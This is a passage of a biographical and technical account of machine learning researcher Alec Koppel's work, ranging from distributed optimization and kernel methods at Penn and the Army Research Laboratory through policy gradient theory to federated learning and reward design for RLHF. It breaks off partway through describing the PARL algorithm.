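# Alec Koppel: career and research, from optimization at Penn to language model alignment at JPMorgan

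## Education, positions held and doctoral research at Penn

Alec Koppel is a machine learning researcher who has worked on mathematical optimization, reinforcement learning and, more recently, the alignment of language models with human preferences. Koppel earned a doctorate in electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017, then spent four years as a scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL). After less than a year working on supply chains at Amazon, Koppel joined JPMorgan Chase's artificial intelligence research group in June 2022. The dates below come from Koppel's curriculum vitae.

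| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| To May 2012 | Washington University in St. Louis | Bachelor's degree in mathematics (May 2011); master's in systems science and mathematics (May 2012) |
| August 2012 – August 2017 | University of Pennsylvania | PhD in electrical and systems engineering; master's in statistics from Penn's Wharton School (both August 2017) |
| July 2013 – July 2017 | US Army Research Laboratory | SMART Fellow, alongside the doctorate |
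| September 2017 – September 2021 | US Army Research Laboratory | Research scientist |
| September 2021 – June 2022 | Amazon | Research scientist |
| June 2022 – | JPMorgan Chase | AI research lead and vice president |

The latest dated evidence for the JPMorgan post is Koppel's affiliation on a co-authored paper of March 2025.

Koppel had ties to the Army before earning the doctorate and co-wrote two ARL technical reports in 2012, one on simulating biologically plausible control and one on coordinating groups of machines. A SMART (Science, Mathematics, and Research for Transformation) fellowship formalized these ties in 2013. SMART is a US Defense Department program that pays for a student's degree in return for a period of civilian work at a sponsoring defense facility. Koppel's sponsor was ARL's Computational and Information Sciences Directorate, which also employed Koppel for the four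 years after graduation.

The stochastic gradient method improves a model step by step, using one or a few data points at each step instead of the whole dataset. In reinforcement learning, Koppel's main subject at ARL, the learner improves a policy, which is a rule, usually with trainable parameters, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner receives a number called the reward after acting, and the usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A language model is also a policy, since it gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to score well on it.

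### The problem of the thesis

In *Stochastic Optimization for Multi-Agent Statistical Learning and Control*, Koppel (2017) studied how a network of machines, such as robots, sensors or computers, can learn together when each one sees only its own stream of data and exchanges messages only with its neighbors. Alejandro Ribeiro of Penn supervised the thesis. Two of the three committee members, Brian Sadler and Jonathan Fink, worked at ARL.

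Koppel acknowledges that sending all the data to one computer is often better than distributing the work. He considers distribution worthwhile only when sending the data would take more resources than computing locally and communicating with neighboring computers. Streaming data are the clearest case, because a central computer would have to collect everything again at every time step.

Koppel wanted training that provably reaches the best model of its kind, a model small enough for a light machine, and predictions good enough to use. No standard type of model offered all three, so the thesis moves from linear models to learned encodings of the data and then to kernel methods. Most of its argument is about why the earlier choices fell short.

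### A price on disagreement

A linear model predicts from a weighted sum of the input's features, and learning means finding the weights. Each agent *j* in the network has its own weights, wⱼ, and each new data point gives it a loss, ℓⱼ(wⱼ), that is large when its prediction is bad. Without a constraint, each agent would fit only its own data stream. A consensus constraint makes the agents pool what they have learned by requiring wⱼ = wₖ for every pair of neighbors. In a connected network, this means all agents end up with the same model.

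Enforcing the equality exactly at every step would take a central coordinator. Koppel instead attaches an adjustable price λⱼₖ to each link (a Lagrange multiplier, in the language of optimization). The network then works on the combined quantity

Σⱼ ℓⱼ(wⱼ) + Σⱼₖ λⱼₖ(wⱼ − wₖ),

where the first sum measures prediction error and the second charges for disagreement. The saddle point method, which goes back to work by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz in the 1950s, moves downhill in the weights and uphill in the prices. One round goes like this:

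1. Each agent sends its current weights and prices to its neighbors and receives theirs.
2. Each agent takes a small step of size η against the slope of its own latest loss, corrected by the prices on its links: new wⱼ = wⱼ − η[∇ℓⱼ(wⱼ) + Σₖ(λⱼₖ − λₖⱼ)].
3. Each link adjusts its price in proportion to the disagreement that remains: new λⱼₖ = λⱼₖ + η(wⱼ − wₖ).

The algorithm also trims weights and prices that stray outside a fixed range.

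In a constructed example, two sensors each estimate a single number. Sensor A's readings center on 0 and sensor B's on 10, and the loss is half the squared error. Each estimate starts at its sensor's own center, the Lagrange multipliers start at zero, and the step size is 0.1. In the first round neither estimate moves, because each already minimizes its own loss, but they differ by 10, so A's multiplier falls to −1 and B's rises to 1. In the second round the multipliers push A's estimate up to 0.2 and B's down to 9.8. The multipliers keep changing as long as the estimates differ. Both estimates settle at 5, where the multipliers balance each sensor's pull toward its own data.

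Koppel measures success by regret, which is the total loss an agent's choices incur across the whole network's data, minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight using all agents' data. Each agent's regret over T steps grows no faster than √T. The bound on average regret per step therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so running four times as long halves it. A central learner can't guarantee a better rate for convex losses in general (convex losses are bowl-shaped, with no false minima). The bound holds however the data arise, provided the losses are convex, their slopes are bounded and the network is connected. Koppel published the method as first author in 2015, with Felicia Jakubiec and Ribeiro.

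The method did less well in a computer security test, in which Koppel used a ring of 50 nodes to tell attackers from harmless users by their connection records. The node under study learned a classifier almost as good as one trained centrally, in line with the theory, but it missed 10 to 15 percent of attackers and flagged 30 to 33 percent of harmless users. These errors came from the linear model, which was too simple for the task, rather than from the optimization. Koppel called the accuracy "reasonable, but not state of the art".

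### Proximity without consensus

Another weakness of consensus is that it makes sense only if all agents draw their data from the same distribution. If the two sensors, A and B, measure the temperature in different rooms, the agreed answer of 5 is wrong for both. *Proximity without Consensus in Online Multi-Agent Optimization*, a 2017 journal paper by Koppel, Sadler and Ribeiro, drops that assumption. Its material forms the third chapter of Koppel's thesis.

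Their replacement is a proximity constraint, h(wⱼ, wₖ) ≤ γ, which requires neighbors' decisions to be close but not equal. Here h measures the gap between two neighbors and γ is the tolerance. If the two sensors may differ by up to 6, the gap must shrink from 10 to 6. Because the loss is squared, splitting those 4 units evenly minimizes the total error. The sensors' decisions become 2 and 8, so each is off by 2 instead of 5, and the total squared error falls from 50 to 8.

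With no constraint, the sensors would estimate 0 and 10 and make no error. Coupling them is worthwhile only when readings are scarce or noisy, so that a neighbor's data add information that a sensor's own data lack. Much then depends on the tolerance, which has to be set using knowledge of how much the true values differ across the network. If it is too tight, the method moves back toward consensus, and if it is too loose, the sensors make no use of each other's data.

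The algorithm changes little. The price on a link now follows the rule

new λ = max{0, (1 − η²δ)λ + η(h − γ)},

so it rises while neighbors are farther apart than the tolerance and sinks back toward zero once they are within it. The small constant δ makes the price leak away slightly at each step, which spares Koppel from having to cap it in advance. The guarantee is weaker than before in one respect. For the average of the models over T steps, the expected loss approaches the best permitted value at the rate 1/√T, but the bound on how badly the agents break the constraints shrinks only like T^(−1/4). Halving that bound takes sixteen times as many steps.

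Koppel compared proximity constraints with consensus constraints on a localization task. Sixty-four sensors were arranged in an 8-by-8 grid over a 1,000-by-1,000-meter square. Each received noisy measurements of its distance to a signal source, and the noise increased with distance. Koppel averaged the results over 100 runs of 1,000 steps each. With proximity constraints, the error of the sensor under study fell to between 0.1 and 1 within 200 steps. With consensus constraints, the same algorithm oscillated and did not appear to find the source. A standard method in which agents average their neighbors' estimates did not appear to find it either.

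This is good evidence for loose coupling, but for a narrower claim than the two-rooms example suggests. There was only one source, so all 64 sensors should eventually have produced the same estimate. Their data differed in quality, and forcing a well-placed sensor to match a badly placed one made the results worse. To make the constraint convex, Koppel also rewrote it as a sum of terms that must not exceed zero, but as printed that sum is always positive, so no set of estimates can satisfy it. The convergence theorem assumes that a solution exists, so it does not cover this run.

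In a second experiment, which more closely resembles the two rooms, 100 sensors estimated a quantity that varied across a 200-meter square. The proximity method far outperformed an estimator that didn't use information from neighboring sensors. It roughly matched a classical estimator that uses the exact correlations between sites, doing better early on and worse later.

### From linear models to kernels

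Linear models remained crude even with proximity constraints. Koppel credits two ARL researchers, Garrett Warnell and Ethan Stump, with turning the work from pure optimization toward statistical learning, and their first joint attempt at a richer model used dictionary learning. This technique describes each data point as a mixture of basic patterns and learns the patterns together with the predictor. It worked well on a tracked ground robot, where the system learned to forecast from camera images and control signals where the robot's steering would go wrong.

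Learning the patterns and the predictor together, however, makes the problem non-convex, so training can settle on a poor solution. This was tolerable for a single robot, but in a network whose agents also had to agree, Koppel found that training was stable only with impractically small steps. In the third part of the thesis, he therefore looks for models that can fit nonlinear patterns while keeping the training problem convex.

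Kernel methods have both properties. A kernel κ(x, x′) scores the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The model predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples:

f(x) = w₁κ(x₁, x) + w₂κ(x₂, x) + … + wₙκ(xₙ, x).

The price is memory. Applied to such a function, one step of the stochastic gradient method reads

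new f = (1 − ηc)f − η ℓ′(f(xₜ), yₜ) κ(xₜ, ·),

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at the latest example and c is a small constant that discourages needlessly complicated functions. The step shrinks all the old weights a little and adds one new term centered on the newest data point. After a million examples the model has a million terms, and every prediction takes a million comparisons. For a machine that learns from a stream, that is fatal.

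Others had already tried forgetting old points, dropping points at random or fixing the number of points in advance. Each method distorts the gradient steps, and in general nobody could show that the steps still led to the best function. Koppel, Warnell, Stump and Ribeiro proposed Parsimonious Online Learning with Kernels (POLK), which prunes the model after every step based on how much error the pruning would introduce.

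POLK first takes the ordinary step and adds the new point. Then, for each stored point, it computes how far the function would move if that point were removed and the remaining weights were refitted by least squares. It deletes the point whose removal moves the function least, refits the weights, and repeats the process. It stops when the next deletion would move the function more than a set budget ε from its position after the unpruned step. The newest point can be deleted too, and may be deleted immediately if it resembles points already stored.

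Pruning within the budget disturbs each gradient by at most ε/η, so everything turns on how the budget relates to the step size. Koppel proves two results for convex losses:

- If the step size shrinks over time in the usual way and the budget shrinks as its square, the function converges to the best one with probability 1. Nothing then limits the number of stored points.
- If the step size stays fixed and the budget is Kη^(3/2) for some constant K, the number of stored points stays below a finite ceiling forever. The function comes within a distance of order √η of the best one again and again, though the theorem does not say that it stays there.

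The model's size has a limit because a new point can enlarge the model only if it differs from everything already stored by at least a fixed amount, and a bounded space has room for only so many points that far apart. The theorem gives no useful number for this limit. In the worst case, the limit depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the space of possible inputs, which grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions. Experiments are needed to show whether the models are small in practice.

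Koppel tested POLK on three classification tasks: synthetic data with 15 clusters, images of textures, and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. He compared it with LIBSVM, a widely used program that needs all the data at once, and with budgeted stochastic gradient descent (BSGD), an earlier streaming method that requires the user to fix the number of stored points beforehand. The table gives the test error of each support vector classifier, with the number of stored points in brackets.

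| Data | POLK | BSGD | LIBSVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clusters | 3.98% (16) | 21.8% (16) | 3.92% (656) |
| MNIST digits | 2.46% (1,086) | 2.67% (1,086) | 1.50% (16,118) |
| Textures | 4.53% (1,171) | 4.72% (1,171) | 3.72% (4,777) |

On MNIST, POLK stored about one fifteenth as many points as LIBSVM but made about 246 mistakes per 10,000 digits, compared with LIBSVM's 150. Whether the saved storage justifies the lower accuracy depends on the machine. POLK did best on the synthetic data, where it kept 16 points for 15 clusters, placed them near the cluster centers, and came within a tenth of a percentage point of LIBSVM's accuracy. On the two realistic tasks, POLK was only slightly more accurate than BSGD, though BSGD had the advantage of using the model size that POLK had found. POLK's main benefit there is that the user chooses an error budget instead of guessing the model size.

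The journal version of POLK appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in January 2019. By then the main competitors to kernel methods were neural networks, which Koppel had conceded in the thesis were mostly more accurate. Koppel attributed the difference to kernel models mapping data to an answer in a single layer, while neural networks first analyze the data at several scales.

Two further chapters extend POLK. One spreads it across a network of agents, with a fixed penalty for disagreement rather than an adjustable one, because a theorem needed to combine adjustable penalties with kernels did not yet exist. The other moves from prediction to decision-making. It uses pruned kernels to estimate the long-run reward of a fixed policy from each starting state, where states vary continuously, as a car's position and speed do. In a simulated task of driving a car out of a valley,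 the method reached a smaller error with fewer stored points than a competing method based on Gaussian processes. Koppel called the harder problem of finding a good policy the "white whale" of reinforcement learning, and left it for after the doctorate.

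## Reinforcement learning at the Army Research Laboratory

As a research scientist at ARL, Koppel worked on learning methods for autonomous systems, especially robots, with Sadler, Stump and Fink, whom Koppel knew from the fellowship. The thesis had left open how to find a good policy. Ekaterina Tolstaya, a Penn doctoral student whom Koppel mentored, led a first attempt with Koppel, Stump and Ribeiro. It used pruned kernels to estimate the long-run reward of each possible action, so that the machine could pick the best one. From 2018 Koppel also worked on policy search, which adjusts the policy directly.

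Koppel also kept working on networks of machines. *Asynchronous and Parallel Distributed Pose Graph Optimization* (Tian, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) presented the first algorithm that lets a team of robots work out their trajectories together as they map their surroundings, without waiting for one another's messages. In 2021, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society gave the paper an honorable mention for its best paper award.

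Much of Koppel's research at ARL came out of mentoring. He lists more than a dozen mentees from these years, from undergraduates to postdoctoral fellows. Kaiqing Zhang, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, spent the summer of 2018 on policy search. Sujay Bhatt of Cornell worked that fall on reducing noise in policy gradients, and Harshat Kumar of Penn studied how much data a related family of methods needs. Amrit Singh Bedi had written papers with Koppel while at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, and became a postdoctoral fellow in 2019. Bedi stayed at ARL until 2022, according to his University of Central Florida faculty page, and later worked with Koppel on language models.

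### When policy gradient methods converge

A policy gradient is the direction in which to change a policy's parameters so that its expected reward rises. The usual formula for it, the policy gradient theorem, is

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Q(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)].

Here θ stands for the parameters, J(θ) for the expected total reward, and π(a | s) for the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Q(s, a) is the average total reward after the learner takes that action in that state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes a reward *t* steps away count γᵗ as much as an immediate one. E is an average over the states and actions the policy visits, with later visits discounted in the same way.

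A method that follows this gradient uphill can stop at any stationary point, where the slope is zero. That point may be a local optimum, which no small change can improve, or a saddle point, which is a peak in some directions and the bottom of a valley in others, so that better policies lie close by. Several standard analyses claimed that policy gradient methods reach a locally optimal policy from any starting point, but Koppel considered those claims faulty. Kaiqing Zhang, Koppel and colleagues explain in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) that the underlying theory supports local optimality only when the method starts near a local optimum. From elsewhere, it guarantees only a stationary point. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), released by outside researchers two months later, describes the situation similarly, calling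 convergence to a stationary point the "folklore guarantee".

Zhang led the paper, and the other co-authors were Hao Zhu and Tamer Başar. "Global" in its title means "from any starting point". The result does not guarantee finding the best policy overall, which is computationally intractable in general.

Before they could prove anything stronger, they had to deal with a bias. Q(s, a) is a sum over an endless future, but a simulation has to stop. In practice, programmers usually stop every run after the same number of steps, which leaves out all later rewards. Zhang and colleagues make the length random:

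1. Draw a length T, where the probability of T = *t* is (1 − γ)γᵗ, and run the policy for T steps. The last state and action then follow exactly the distribution that the theorem calls for.
2. Draw a second length T′, using √γ in place of γ, and continue from that state and action for T′ steps. Add up the rewards, multiplying the one at step *t* by γ^(t/2).
3. Multiply the sum by ∇log π(a | s)/(1 − γ), using the state and action from the end of the first run, and move the parameters a small step in that direction.

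The sum is correct on average because the random stopping supplies the other half of the discount. With γ = 0.97, the second run reaches step 50 with probability 0.467, and the reward there has a weight of 0.467, so its average weight is 0.467², or 0.218, which is 0.97⁵⁰. An earlier version put the whole discount into the stopping probability. That is also unbiased, but an unusually long run can produce an enormous estimate. Splitting the discount keeps every estimate below a fixed limit, which the proof about saddle points requires.

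Because the gradient estimates are unbiased, the tools of general stochastic optimization apply. If the step size shrinks in the usual way, the method converges to stationary points with probability 1. Bringing the expected squared length of the gradient below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps.

To get past saddle points, the algorithm enlarges its step at regular intervals. Sampling noise pushes the parameters in many directions, and near a saddle a larger step amplifies any movement along the direction that leads uphill. This works only if there is noise in that direction, which requires conditions on both the rewards and the policy. All rewards must have the same sign and stay a minimum distance from zero, because a sampled gradient is a multiple of Q and vanishes when Q does. The policy must be smooth, and every possible change to its parameters must alter the action probabilities in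 some state it visits (its Fisher information matrix must be positive definite).

The condition on rewards is easy to meet by adding a constant C to every reward. This raises every policy's total by the same C/(1 − γ), so the best policy does not change. Practitioners had long adjusted rewards to improve learning, and meeting this condition may be one reason that helps.

Under these conditions, the method has a high probability of finding an approximate local optimum, meaning a point where the slope is at most ε and the upward curvature is at most a multiple of √ε. If every saddle has some direction that curves upward, a point that meets both limits with ε = 0 is a true local optimum. The bound on the number of steps grows like ε⁻⁹, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the tolerated slope multiplies the bound by about 500. The result answers the theoretical question but gives little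 indication of how long training takes.

Koppel and his coauthors tested each method 30 times on a simulated pendulum that has to swing up and stay upright. Removing the bias barely improved the results. The random-length method did about as well as REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient algorithm, which used episodes of a fixed 66 steps. Adding the periodic larger steps produced higher rewards. With 10 added to every reward, so that some were positive and others negative, the same method did worse and its results varied more from run to run.

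This result fits the theory but doesn't confirm it. The shift changed the size of the rewards as well as their signs, and nobody checked whether the runs with lower rewards had stopped at saddle points. The authors also treated the policy, a small neural network, as satisfying their conditions, but it doesn't do so everywhere. If all the weights in the last layer are zero, changing the earlier weights has no effect on the actions.

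Other researchers proved convergence to the best policy in narrower problems, such as those with a finite number of states or linear dynamics. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) surveys that work. Koppel's group also changed the policy itself. *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (2021), which Bedi led, studies policies that draw actions from heavy-tailed distributions, which produce extreme actions more often than the usual bell curve does.

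### Goals other than total reward

The work described so far assumes that the goal is to collect as much reward as possible, but some goals can't be expressed that way. A robot exploring a building, for example, should spread its time over all the rooms. No fixed reward per room expresses this, because the value of entering a room depends on how much time the robot already spends there. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) extends policy gradients to such goals. Junyu Zhang, then at the University of Minnesota, led the paper, with Koppel, Bedi, Csaba Szepesvári and Mengdi Wang as co-authors. It appeared as a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

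The paper is built around the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state and action:

λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. The authors leave it out, which changes only the scale. Total reward is the sum over time of γᵗ times the expected reward at step *t*. Grouping the terms by state and action instead of by time gives

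total reward = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ r(s, a) λ(s, a).

The total reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure, since each share of discounted time is multiplied by a fixed reward. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a policy spends 70 percent of its discounted time on an action with reward 2 and the rest on actions with reward 0, its total reward is 10 × 0.7 × 2 = 14.

A general utility is any function F(λ) of these shares, and the paper covers the concave (dome-shaped) ones. Examples are the entropy of the time spent in each state, which is highest when the time is spread evenly; total reward minus a penalty that grows steeply as the policy approaches a limit on some unwanted quantity; and closeness to demonstrated behavior.

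The usual policy gradient fails for these goals because it requires Q(s, a), a sum of rewards fixed in advance, and no such rewards exist when F is curved. The Bellman equation, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that follow it, fails for the same reason.

One way around this uses calculus. For a tiny change of policy, each share matters only through its marginal value, which is how fast F rises as that share grows. If the marginal values are held fixed and treated as rewards, the ordinary policy gradient for those rewards is the gradient of F.

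In a constructed example with the entropy goal, −Σ p log p, a policy spends 0.9 of its time in one state and 0.1 in another. The marginal value of a share *p* is −log p − 1, which is about −0.89 for the common state and 1.30 for the rare one, so the gradient pushes the policy toward the rare state. Moving one hundredth of the total time there raises the entropy by about 0.02. The marginal values converge as the shares even out. At 0.5 each, both are about −0.31, and the gradient no longer favors either state.

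In a two-state example the shares are easy to read off. In a large problem, estimating them all accurately takes a great deal of data. The paper's remedy is to search for the marginal values and the gradient together. It relies on a standard fact about concave functions, that

F(λ) = min over z of [Σ z(s, a) λ(s, a) − F*(z)].

Here *z* is any trial set of rewards and F* is the Fenchel dual of F, which can be worked out beforehand. The minimum occurs when *z* equals the marginal values. The sum inside the brackets is the average reward the policy would earn if *z* were the reward, and it can be estimated directly from sample runs.

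The algorithm first records a batch of runs under the current policy. It then makes two small updates for each recorded step in turn. One lowers the trial reward of the state and action just visited and corrects all the trial rewards using F*. The other moves an estimate *x* of the gradient toward the ordinary policy gradient for the current trial rewards. Once *x* settles, the algorithm moves the policy a step in that direction and starts over. The method resembles the saddle point method in Koppel's thesis, but uses trial rewards in place of penalties on disagreement. With *n* runs, the error in the estimated gradient shrinks like 1/√n.

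The convergence result is stronger than the one in the 2019 paper. The objective is a single dome as a function of the occupancy measure, even though it can have many hills and valleys as a function of the policy's parameters. If parameters and occupancy measures correspond one to one, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, every stationary point is a best policy. Junyu Zhang and colleagues call this hidden convexity. After *t* steps with exact gradients, the shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant divided by *t*. If F curves downward strongly enough everywhere, the shortfall shrinks exponentially. Even for ordinary total reward, the 1/*t* rate improved on 1/√*t*, the best earlier rate for policies stored as a table. Making the bound on the shortfall 100 times smaller takes 100 times as many steps at the new rate, compared with 10,000 times as many at the old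 one.

A table with one probability for each state and action meets the one-to-one condition, as long as every state has some chance of being the starting state. Neural networks generally do not, because many settings of the weights produce the same policy.

The experiments used Frozen Lake, a small computer game in which a player with four possible moves crosses a 16-square grid of ice without falling into holes. The estimated gradients came to point in nearly the same direction as gradients computed by brute force. After 100,000 games with the entropy goal, the learned policy covered the grid much better than random movement did. In a version with obstacles, a policy trained only for reward earned the most but also hit the most obstacles, while the heaviest penalty produced the fewest hits and the lowest reward.

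These are checks that the method works as intended, on a problem small enough to inspect by eye. The convergence theorem does not cover them because they use a softmax policy, in which adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves its action probabilities unchanged.

### The Army's account of the research

The U.S. Army's press release *Army Research Leads to More Effective Training Model for Robots* (December 29, 2020) described the work's military purpose. The Army was planning for "multi-domain operations", in which machines that can learn would operate alongside soldiers. Koppel said that learning would let the machines adapt to changing battlefield conditions, and that the plan depended on obtaining good policies efficiently. He said prevailing practice "demands astronomical sample complexity, such as thousands of years of simulated gameplay". Sample complexity is the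 amount of experience a learner needs, and for ground robots that experience is expensive to collect.

In SciTechDaily's *U.S. Army Research Leads to More Effective Training Model for Robots* (2021), a reprint that names the NeurIPS paper as the research it covers, Koppel was optimistic that robots equipped with reinforcement learning will help soldiers with exploration, reconnaissance and risk assessment. Koppel said that making this happen is "essential to what motivates which research problems I dedicate my efforts".

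According to the release, the research makes the results of training more predictable and so more practical for physical systems, "especially ground robots". The paper includes no experiments with robots. Its algorithm keeps a separate trial reward for every state and action, which is easy for the 64 combinations in Frozen Lake but impossible for a vehicle whose position and speed vary continuously. The paper also doesn't compare how much data its method and existing ones need to learn the same task, and 100,000 games is a lot for a grid of 16 squares. The researchers described the paper as "purely theoretical" and declined to speculate about its uses.

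Koppel described the method more cautiously than the Army did, calling it "a step towards breaking existing sample efficiency barriers". FedScoop's *The Army looks to pave way for autonomous vehicles* presented the research as a possible way to help vehicles navigate battlefields, with goals such as speed, avoiding objects and human safety.

Koppel's stated next step was to apply general utilities to teams of learning agents. Junyu Zhang, Bedi, Wang and Koppel published a method for this at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2022.

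## Industry work and the turn to reward design

Koppel worked on sourcing, which means choosing which suppliers to buy goods from, in Amazon's Supply Chain Optimization Technologies division. At JPMorgan, Koppel became a research lead in the Multiagent Learning and Simulation group.

Much of what Koppel published from JPMorgan is unrelated to alignment. Koppel has published several papers on mean-field games, which model a very large crowd, such as the traders in a market, where each member responds to the crowd's overall behavior instead of to particular rivals. In 2023 Zaman, Koppel, Bhatt and Başar published a way to learn an equilibrium of such a game from one agent's experience, without a simulator that supplies the state of the crowd.

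Zeng led another project, on dividing scarce resources without payments. Without prices to discourage them, people may claim more than they need. The method gives up some total benefit to weaken the incentive to lie. Koppel also led a 2024 paper on offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has only a fixed set of past records and can't try anything new.

### The collaboration behind the alignment work

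Koppel's alignment work grew out of his collaboration with Bedi, who had moved to the University of Maryland by January 2022. *On the Hidden Biases of Policy Mirror Ascent in Continuous Action Spaces* (Bedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022), released that month, lists Bedi and Souradip Chakraborty at Maryland and Koppel at Amazon. Chakraborty, a doctoral student, later led most of the group's papers on reward design and alignment. The January paper continued the ARL work on heavy-tailed policies. Many convergence proofs assume that the size of ∇log π is bounded. With a bell-curve policy, it grows without limit as actions become more extreme, but a heavy-tailed Cauchy policy keeps it bounded.

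Two papers from June 2022 added Furong Huang and Dinesh Manocha, both at Maryland, as coauthors. One was FedBC, described below. The other was *Posterior Coreset Construction with Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2022). Its learner builds a model of its surroundings and discards past experiences that add little to the model, much as POLK discards data points. Discarding them cut running time by up to half in some simulated control tasks.

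Mengdi Wang of Princeton had written with Koppel and Bedi since the 2020 paper on general utilities. She joined the Maryland group for *STEERING*, a paper on exploration released in January 2023. Bedi moved to the University of Central Florida a year later.

### FedBC: a shared model and many local ones

In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The server sends out the current model, the devices improve it on their own data, and the server averages the results. The averaged model may work poorly for some devices if their data differ. For example, a shared model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard can miss a user's style, but one user's typing may not be enough data to train a separate model.

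Bedi, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *FedBC*, let each device keep its own model, provided it stays near the shared one. This applies the proximity constraints of Koppel's thesis to a network with a server at its center:

minimize Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) subject to ‖xᵢ − z‖² ≤ γᵢ for every device *i*.

Here fᵢ is the loss on device *i*'s data, xᵢ is that device's model, *z* is the shared model and γᵢ is the tolerance. Setting every γᵢ to zero brings back consensus. One round goes like this:

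1. The server sends *z* to a random selection of devices.
2. Each selected device takes several gradient steps to reduce fᵢ(xᵢ) + λᵢ(‖xᵢ − z‖² − γᵢ), where λᵢ is its price for straying from the shared model.
3. The device raises λᵢ if its model is outside the tolerance and lowers it if the model is inside.
4. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by its λᵢ, and uses the result as the new *z*.

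The weighting matters because standard averaging gives devices with more data more influence on the shared model. In a synthetic test with 30 users, FedBC's shared model ended up almost equally accurate for the users with the most and the least data. With standard averaging, the accuracy gap between them could still reach 100 percentage points after nearly 200 rounds.

The researchers also tested FedBC on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes. They varied how many classes each device mostly saw and how unevenly the data were spread. FedBC's shared model was the most accurate in 12 of 15 settings, though some of its leads were small enough to be due to chance. In one of its better results, it reached 66.8 percent accuracy, compared with 58.9 percent for standard averaging and 64.0 percent for q-FedAvg, a variant designed for fairness.

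FedBC's local models did less well. Per-FedAvg, a method built for personalization, beat them in all 15 settings. When the researchers added a similar training step to FedBC, the combination beat Per-FedAvg in 10 of the 15. Letting the models differ therefore helped the shared model more than the local ones, which is surprising because FedBC gives each device its own model.

The convergence theorem guarantees that the shared model gets close to a stationary point, but the remaining error grows with the square of the difference between the devices' gradients. The guarantee is therefore weakest when those gradients differ most, which is where the method should be most useful. The theorem also takes the tolerances as given, whereas in the experiments they started at zero and grew by a rule of thumb.

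### Choosing a reward for an agent that will respond to it

FedBC takes each device's loss as given, but in 2023 the group turned to how to choose the reward. That July, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) presented their first version of this work, *Aligning Agent Policy with Principal Interests*, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal sets the incentives and an agent responds in its own interest. In one example, a government sets tax rates, a household decides how much to work and buy, and the government judges the effect on social welfare. In another, a designer who wants a robot arm to use little energy decides where to put a workbench, and the arm learns to carry parts to it.

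Both are bilevel optimization problems, in which the value of an outer choice depends on the solution of an inner problem:

maximize G(x, θ\*(x)) over x, where θ\*(x) is the θ that maximizes V(x, θ).

The designer picks the reward parameters *x*. The agent then finds its best policy parameters θ\* for that reward, and the designer judges the resulting behavior by G.

A constructed example, in which the designer chooses a number x and the agent responds with a number θ, shows why the agent's response matters. The agent maximizes xθ − θ²/2, so its best choice is θ = x. The designer wants θ to be near 3 but also wants to avoid large rewards, and so maximizes −(θ − 3)² − 0.1x². Substituting θ = x gives −(x − 3)² − 0.1x², which is highest at x = 6/2.2, or about 2.73. The designer's score there is about −0.82.

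If the designer treats θ as fixed, the first term no longer depends on *x*, so lowering *x* to cut the cost seems to be the only way to improve the score. The agent responds with a lower θ, the designer lowers *x* again, and *x* and θ both end at 0, where the score is −9. Each step looked like an improvement to the designer, who ignored how the reward affects the agent. At *x* = 1, for instance, raising *x* changes the score by −0.2 per unit directly, but by +4 per unit through θ.

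### PARL

The group released the work as a preprint, *Aligning Agent Policy with Externalities*, in August 2023. A revised version, PARL, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. Chakraborty again led the work, and Huazheng Wang of Oregon State University joined as a co-author. The acknowledgments list support from the Army, Amazon and JPMorgan, the three organizations Koppel had worked for since completing a doctorate.

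The revision made human feedback the main focus. RLHF for control tasks usually repeats three steps: train a policy on the current reward model, ask people to compare pairs of its runs, and refit the reward model to their answers. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) criticize the refit for treating the comparisons as fixed data. The policy produces the runs, so changing the reward model also changes what people will compare.

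The reward model predicts people's answers with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

where R is the total reward the model assigns to a run. If A's total is higher by 1, the predicted probability is 73 percent. PARL's outer objective is the average log-probability that the model gives to people's actual answers, on runs from the policy that is best for that same model. Its gradient has two parts. One improves the predictions on the current runs, as the ordinary refit does. The other accounts for the change in the runs.

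The argument for the second part is weaker here than in the one-number example, where the designer's score depended directly on what the agent did. PARL's objective for RLHF measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices, not how much they like the behavior. The second part therefore favors policies whose runs are easy to compare, whether or not the behavior is good. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly and the comparisons cover enough kinds of behavior, the ordinary refit recovers those preferences whichever policy produced the runs. The shift matters more when the model is too simple or comparisons are scarce, which is often the case in practice.

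The algorithm, A-PARL, repeats the following steps:

1. Take K policy gradient steps on the current reward, to approximate the agent's best policy.
2. Estimate how that policy would change if the reward parameters changed.
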